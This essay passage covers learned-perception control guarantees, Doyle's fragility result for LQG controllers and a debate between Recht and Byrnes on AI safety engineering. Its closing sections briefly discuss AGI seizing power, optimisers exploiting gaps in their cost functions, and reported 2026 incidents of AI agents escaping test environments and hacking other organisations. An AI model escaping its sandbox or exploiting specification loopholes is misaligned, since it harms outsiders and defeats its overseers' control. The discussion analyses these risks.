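Their experiments used a double integrator in two dimensions that had to follow a repeating path. In the simpler setting, 64 × 64 pixel images showed a blurry white circle on a black background. The other setting used dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a visual odometry system that compared each new image with about 200 reference images. Standard controllers, designed as if the camera were an ordinary noisy sensor, drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. The robust controllers stayed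 close to the training data, even with visual odometry, whose errors may jump when it matches the wrong features. The group reported the median and quartiles of 200 runs, which show typical behaviour but cannot confirm a worst-case bound. The simulated car also moved exactly according to the known linear model, so the camera was the only unknown.

### How much perception data a guarantee needs

A sensor with a low average error on test images can still cause a controller to fail. Dean and Recht (2020) showed this in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* with a one-state unstable system. Its sensor is perfect within a bounded region except at one point, and it reads zero at that point and everywhere outside the region. A random test inside the region would almost surely find no error. Yet they constructed a reference path that takes the system to the faulty point, after which it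 leaves the region and diverges. Feedback control therefore needs a bound on the error at every point where the system may operate.

Dean and Recht obtained such a bound for a simple learning method. During training, a second sensor, noisy but easy to interpret, labels each image with a position. For a new image, the method averages the labels of similar training images. Averaging over more images reduces the noise but also includes images taken further away. The controller then applies certainty equivalence to this estimate. If the engineer drives the machine evenly over the whole region, the extra cost shrinks as T^(−1/(d+4)), where d is now the number of quantities that determine the image.

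This rate is very slow. Halving the cost bound takes 64 times as much data if the camera image depends on two coordinates, and 1,024 times as much if it depends on six, such as the full position and orientation of a drone. Each image must also correspond to a unique position, so two identical stretches of corridor would violate the assumption. In the driving simulation, the image depended on the car's heading as well as its position, and the circles it drove in training covered the possible views only sparsely.

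### Carrying the idea to nonlinear systems

When a linear model does not describe a machine, control theorists often use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep h from falling faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the state must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer. At each moment, a computer finds the input that meets this condition and is closest to the one an ordinary controller proposes.

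A sensor error can defeat this filter. For a cart at position x whose input is its speed, with a wall at position 1, setting h = 1 − x and α(h) = h limits the speed to 1 − x. If the sensor reads 0.2 too low, the cart is still moving at 0.2 when it reaches the wall. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for the largest possible error. Here the margin lowers the permitted speed by 0.2, and the cart stops in time. In general the margin also grows with the size of the input, because uncertainty about the state may also make the effect of a strong input uncertain. The problem stays convex, so a computer can solve it while the machine runs.

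The same calculation gives the largest sensor error the design can tolerate at each state. The tolerance is large where the input has a strong effect on safety, or where the machine would move away from danger on its own. Elsewhere the engineer needs more training images, so the method is useful for planning data collection as well as for control.

The group simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance, and estimated its position and tilt from camera images using a model trained on 800 images. When the filter allowed for errors of up to 0.2, the vehicle stayed in its safe region, but with the ordinary filter it left the region from the same starting point. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not cover that run. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the filter break its constraint at a high penalty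 so that the computer can always find an input. The filter may then fail to enforce the limit.

### Where the error bounds come from

All these guarantees assume a known worst-case bound on the disturbance, the model error or the slope of the sensor error. Data are a poor source of such bounds. Suppose an engineer records independent gusts of wind for an hour and uses the strongest as her bound. If conditions stay the same, there is an even chance that the next hour will bring a stronger one. The bootstrap worked well for the model errors of the 2017 paper, but Dean and colleagues point out that it typically gives no consistent estimate of a maximum.

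They also point out that each new controller designed from data takes the machine to different states, where the camera records different images, so an error rate measured under the old controller may not hold under the new one. A statistical guarantee has to account for this shift. Accepting a small probability of failure instead of requiring a worst-case bound can still demand a lot of data. For one common measure of rare, severe losses, they cite a need for billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 percent reliability.

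## What Recht says about AI safety, and how it holds up

In his early talks on this research, Recht said the eventual aim was safe learning systems. By 2026 he saw a smaller role for mathematics in achieving it. He explained his view that March in *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for his graduate course on feedback and learning.

Recht compares two engineering cultures in the post. In his account, AI researchers build first, fix faults as they appear, and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Control theorists work on aircraft and other machines whose failure can kill, so they put safety first and try to achieve it with more mathematics. Recht finds both approaches unsatisfactory.

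He also remarks that "AI Safety people" seem to think the way to get safe AI is to spend billions of dollars building a superintelligence. This resembles OpenAI's founding message, which he had criticised the year before. The remark does not describe Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Aaronson 2026). In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that safety advocates were clashing over strategy. Recht's remark works better as a criticism of the AI companies, which state this aim openly, than of everyone who worries about AI.

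### Optimisation as a foundation

Recht's main argument concerns optimal control, the theory of choosing inputs that minimise a given quantity. LQR is its simplest case. He points out that optimal control is the foundation of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and of plans for AI that improves itself.

In its most ambitious form, optimal control is a method for making every decision under uncertainty. The decision-maker writes down the right cost function, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) traces a related history from the 1940s, when mathematicians who wanted computers to act as ideal rational agents came to treat every decision as a statistical question of risk. According to The Living Library, Recht also urges readers to resist powerful technology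 interests that want to drive public policy.

His technical objection is that almost nobody can follow the recipe. The general method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best course of action from every state. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht writes that this is practical for linear systems with quadratic costs and for problems with a few discrete states and actions. If ten numbers describe the state and each can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ states.

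Noisy measurements make the problem even harder, because the controller must then plan for every estimate of the state that future measurements might produce. Recht notes that such problems are at best PSPACE-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is always fast, and at worst undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them all. Engineers therefore use approximations and can never be sure that they are solving the original problem. Recht concludes that a superintelligent optimiser would not really be solving optimisation problems either, and that what it would be doing is "anyone's guess".

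This argument rules out a perfect optimiser, but an imperfect one can still be powerful (see the writer Gwern's 2014 essay *Complexity No Bar to AI*). Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, yet programs beat the best human players. Hardness results also describe the worst cases in a class of problems, which a system may rarely encounter. Some approximations even have guarantees, such as the conservative one that Dean and colleagues substituted for their own intractable design problem.

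Recht's best answer is that he called approximate optimisers unpredictable and never called them weak. Their unpredictability counts against any forecast that assumes an AI will find the true optimum of its cost function, as some stories of AI catastrophe do, but it is no reason to expect the AI to be harmless.

### Doyle's counterexample

Recht has more sympathy for the modest view that optimal control is a convenient way to organise a design. An engineer can adjust the weights Q and R instead of a few dozen separate gains. For a time, this approach also seemed to provide robustness without extra design work. Recht's *Structured Uncertainties* (2026) cites a classic result that an LQR controller stays stable if the machine responds to inputs more than half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit. This holds in continuous time, and only if the controller can measure the whole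 state.

In 1978 John Doyle showed that the guarantee disappears when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. The abstract of his paper on the guaranteed margins of LQG controllers reads, in full, "There are none." His machine has two states, and a sensor measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here v is the sensor noise, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal input is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, where d = 2 + √(4 + ρ) and ρ is the intensity of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise.

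Take q = ρ = 60, which are not Doyle's numbers but make both f and d equal to 10. If the controller could measure both states, it would stabilise the machine for any m above 0.2. With the filter, stability requires every coefficient of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial to be positive, and the constant coefficient is

1 − (m − 1)fd

This becomes negative once m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd), or 1.01. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than the model assumes therefore makes the machine unstable, as does one about 7 percent weaker. With q = ρ = 10,000, the upper margin falls to about 0.01 percent, and larger values of q and ρ can make it arbitrarily small.

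The trouble comes from the filter, which predicts the machine's motion from the inputs the machine is assumed to have received. If the actuator is stronger than expected, the prediction is wrong in proportion to the input, and the gains f and d both amplify the error. Designers raise f to get tighter control and d when they trust the sensor more, but both changes reduce the error the controller can tolerate, even as they improve its performance on paper.

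The machine is not especially hard to control. A controller that reacts only to the smoothed rate of change of the measurement, with transfer function −8s/(0.05s + 1)², stabilises it for any m between about 0.25 and 4. This calculation is not in Doyle's paper. The simpler controller has a higher average cost when m is exactly 1, because the LQG controller is optimal there. The comparison supports Recht's warning that a designer who only minimises cost gets "cheap, fragile garbage".

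The example also shows how much data it can take to reach the small model error that the group's LQG theorem requires. Raising q = ρ from 60 to 10,000 makes the upper margin about 100 times smaller. If the estimation error shrinks as 1/√N, the engineer needs roughly 10,000 times as many experiments to reduce the error by the same factor.

However, Doyle proved only that no margin holds for every LQG controller. Many individual designs tolerate substantial errors, so Recht overstates the problem when he writes that estimating the state makes the policy "exceptionally fragile". He is more careful in *Small World Models* (2026), which discusses control theorist Karl Åström's example of two systems that behave almost identically without feedback. The same controller works on one and fails catastrophically on the other. Recht doubts that this reveals a widespread problem. He thinks most small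 robotics demonstrations don't need sophisticated robust control, though complex aerospace systems do.

A different weakness appears when a machine has several connected control loops. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht describes a system that tolerates an error of size 2 if the error affects all channels equally, but only 0.004 if errors can link one channel to another. A two-by-two matrix with ½ on the diagonal and 250 in one corner behaves this way. The system amplifies signals passing from the second channel to the first by a factor of 250. A leak of 0.004 in the other direction completes a loop with a gain of 250 × 0.004 = 1, and the system becomes unstable. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem.

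Recht applies this lesson to AI. He argues that if a robustness problem appears even in simple linear systems, nobody should just hope that it is absent from hard nonlinear ones, and he recommends a little mathematics as a corrective to "YOLO scaling". That is a reason for caution about large AI models, but the calculation covers only linear systems and doesn't estimate how fragile a language model is.

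### Simulation and pilot programmes

Engineers can build robustness into the design problem, as the Berkeley group did. Recht objects that robust control is difficult, that universities seldom teach it, and that people dislike the conservative controllers it produces. In *At least it's an ethos?* he concludes that robustness ultimately comes from engineering expertise and years of work in simulation and pilot programmes.

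This relies heavily on testing, and Recht described the limits of testing six weeks later in *Reticulating Splines* (2026). Roboticists often train a controller in a simulator and then transfer it to a real robot, but nobody knows how accurate the simulator has to be. In one autonomous-driving paper his class discussed, a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. In other cases, a subtle error can ruin the result. The model must be "perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't identify those places in advance.

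A popular remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random and train a controller that works well on average. Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be. A controller that works well on average can also fail disastrously in rare cases. Engineers can instead search for the simulator parameters that cause the most trouble, but a controller may still learn quirks of the simulator that do not exist in the real world.

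In practice, Recht writes, teams deploy a system, see what goes wrong, add a few thousand lines of code to the simulator and try again. He hints that he is also thinking of AI coding agents. He concedes, with some irony, that this approach has "been great working so far". Repeated patching is sensible when failures are visible and do little damage, but it is a poor way to handle failures that go unnoticed or can't be undone.

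### Systems without a specification

Steven Byrnes discusses that kind of failure in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering research firm before working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a capable human. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised people worried about AI extinction risk for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes's reply is also relevant to Recht's appeal to engineering.

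According to Byrnes, engineers who build highly reliable devices know exactly what each device should do in every situation that matters, and which conditions it will face. They also understand it well enough to predict its performance from its components. They compare detailed test measurements with those predictions, so a test can expose a gap in their understanding even when the device passes. Some of his colleagues built a component of the Parker Solar Probe this way. It worked in the sun's corona, although nobody could fully reproduce those conditions beforehand.

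Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody could specify what it should do on a given day, since much of its value would come from ideas nobody has had yet. The Berkeley group's guarantees require an engineer to supply the limits and the error bound, which nobody could do for such an AGI.

One possible answer is to specify only what the system must avoid, as the group did with its constrained controllers. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests a related approach from Nancy Leveson, whose accident-prevention methods use control theory to identify the conditions that make an unwanted outcome possible. Byrnes doubts that prohibitions make the task easy, because a capable AGI would find loopholes in a precise list and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of a vague rule. An engineer can write a speed limit as an inequality and measure whether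 a car obeys it, but can't do the same for "do not break the law".

Recht's best answer would be that engineers also gain confidence through pilot programmes, without a complete theory of the machine. Byrnes accepts trial and error where tests are cheap and closely match real use. He worries about cases where they don't match. A car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain, and an AGI with the opportunity to seize power would be in a situation that no safe test had reproduced. Recht's own account of simulators supports Byrnes, since both say that a system can do well in tests that leave out an important feature of real use.

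Recht and Byrnes agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Byrnes regards high-reliability engineering as the bare minimum for AGI, even though nobody yet knows how to apply it, and he faults the companies racing to build AGI for lacking the culture and the time to apply it. Recht also objects to building first and fixing later. They disagree about whether an AI that kills people on a large scale is a serious prospect.

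### Paperclips and chatbots

Recht had dismissed such scenarios in August 2025 in *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (Recht, 2025), where he accused AI safety developers of "general blindness" to what harm might mean. He wrote that they had worried about an AI that kills humanity while making paperclips and a robot that kills its owner's pet while fetching coffee, but ignored warnings, going back to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, about the dangers of people interacting with machine-generated text. He pointed to news reports of a suicide, a public psychotic episode and users' despair when a company changed a model they regarded as a companion. That same month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025) describes their suit as the first wrongful-death action against the company.

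Readers can judge this charge on the evidence about chatbots, without control theory. Recht offered a randomised trial "showing that chatbots immiserate people" to anyone who dismissed the reports as anecdotes. If he meant *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial supports a weaker claim. The researchers assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no overall difference between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use it more. The researchers asked every participant to use a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one.

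Later evidence is more favourable to Recht. A 28-day experiment with 12,365 French adults found that talking to a chatbot can leave people lonelier even when they think the conversation went well (Fortune, 2026). But Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported in March 2025 that OpenAI researchers had worked on the 981-person trial with the MIT Media Lab. So at least one of the companies he attacked was studying this harm before he wrote, though it may not have acted on the results.

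Recht later used a version of the coffee example himself. In *Maximum Principles*, he explained cost functions with a robot that must make coffee without running over his dog, and he gave the dog's death a very high cost. A week later, in *At least it's an ethos?*, he wrote that designers must put everything they might care about into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution. The paperclip story illustrates the same problem, because a system that minimises a cost may sacrifice whatever the cost leaves out. A chatbot may do the same if a company optimises it for engagement without counting loneliness. This connection is an inference from his posts, but it suggests that the distant paperclip scenario and the present harm from chatbots can have a common cause.

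Recht can still reply that the harm to users is already happening, while the paperclip machine is imaginary. Recent events have weakened this contrast. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the two companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations, and that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations.

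The incidents support Recht's case for careful engineering. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributed Anthropic's to human error and reported that experts saw a need for more rigorous test environments. The breaches also went unnoticed at first, much as the nominal controller in the 2017 simulation failed without warning. But the incidents count against his treatment of harmful side effects as science fiction, because AI systems that were not perfect optimisers harmed outsiders during a test.
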